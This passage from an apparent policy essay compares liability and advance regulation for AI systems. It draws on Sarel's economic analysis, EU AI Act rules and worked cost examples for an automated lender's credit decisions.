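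### Should liability come first?

Economists and lawyers disagree about how much a mixed system should rely on liability and how much on regulation. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) applied Shavell's four considerations to ChatGPT and found that three mostly favoured liability. Developers know more than regulators about their systems, many can pay for moderate harm, and lawsuits are usually cheaper to run than a regulator. The fourth, the chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit, favoured regulation, because misinformation can harm many people slightly and the model may have changed by the time anyone sues.

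The EU's plans at the time combined liability and regulation according to how risky a system was. Sarel objected that these risk categories don't follow the distinctions that matter in economics. One is whether the loss falls on someone outside the contract. If a lawyer relies on a false answer from ChatGPT, the lawyer's own loss is a matter for the contract with OpenAI, however large the risk, but a client's loss is not. Another is whether victims could have taken precautions, which affects the choice between strict liability and negligence.

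Credit scoring fits the EU's categories better than ChatGPT does. A refused applicant has no say in the contract between the lender and the developer, and can do little to prevent an error in a file she hasn't seen. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the legal category matches the economic argument in this case.

Kretschmer and colleagues wanted liability to be the main tool. They criticised the draft AI Act for demanding data "free of errors and complete", which they considered unrealistic, and for relying on human overseers who may react too slowly. They would still ban some uses in advance, but they suggested replacing the complex high-risk rules with a simple duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly. For systems that companies keep updating, the developer and deployer would share this duty, and the developer could not pass it on by contract.

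Their division of liability depends on where a problem comes from. Suppose a car park uses software to read number plates. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should update the software. If a driver uses a fake plate to get in, the operator bears the loss. If a system keeps learning from its users and people manipulate it, the developer and the operator would both be liable.

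Supporters of advance rules can reply that liability often starts too late or not at all. If only 20% of victims succeed, paying their claims would still cost the lender less than checking its risky decisions. A duty to correct the system would do more than damages, because one successful complaint could help everyone affected by the same fault. But a mistaken refusal isn't always unlawful, and the duty would have no effect until somebody found the breach.

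Liability also relies on evidence that companies may not keep unless a rule requires it. Sarel accepted that the AI Act's record-keeping duties would help preserve evidence for later lawsuits. Malgieri and Pasquale, who favour licensing, would add that a regulator has fewer good options once people depend on a product.

Advance rules have also had practical problems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements, explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, making compliance more burdensome than expected. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it will apply to new AI products for almost a year before most of the high-risk requirements do. In effect, liability will come before advance rules for physical injuries, but not for a borrower's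 financial loss.

### How a combination can fail

Shavell found that liability and regulation usually work better together than either does alone, but that result assumes that companies that comply with the regulation can still be held liable. If compliance is a complete defence, companies have a reason to do no more than the regulation requires. Suppose enough victims win their claims that the lender checks the risky half of its decisions, for a total cost of €1.15 million. A regulator then requires a 30-second human approval of every decision, and courts excuse any lender that complies. The lender can spend €25,000 on approvals and drop its earlier checks. If the approvals catch almost nothing, the total cost rises to nearly €3.2 million.

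A narrower compliance defence weakens liability less. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but not merely because the product complied. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care that a victim can still challenge. These limits leave companies less certain about what they owe, but give them a reason to deal with risks that the rules missed.

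The opposite link, where breaking a rule automatically leads to liability, can cause waste. Sarel, following Shavell, warns that some companies will then comply even where compliance costs more than the harm it prevents. A lender with only safe applicants might spend €20 on each check to prevent €3 of harm.

Adding a second layer of protection can also cost more than it saves. Suppose the lender's checks already catch every error in the risky half, leaving only 50 errors elsewhere. Ten of those 50 victims appeal, as do 1,500 people whom the lender rightly refused. Reviewing these appeals costs €30,200 and recovers €30,000. If the checks caught only half of the errors in the risky group, the same right of appeal would save borrowers almost €300,000 more than it cost. Appeals are most useful as a backup when the checks are imperfect.

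Businesses may pass the cost of overlapping rules on to customers, and Sarel adds that small developers may leave the market. Legislators can avoid some of this duplication. For example, financial companies in the EU already report major computer incidents under another law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these companies would have to file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals.

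A remedy after harm can also become an excuse to remove protection before it. Sarel describes how a regulator may relax its oversight because it expects lawsuits to deter companies. Legislators can make the same choice openly, as Colorado did when it repealed duties that applied before harm, or leave it to businesses, as California did by letting them offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

In the lender example, replacing the checks on risky applications with a right of appeal would save the lender about €966,000 a year, but borrowers would lose another €2.37 million.
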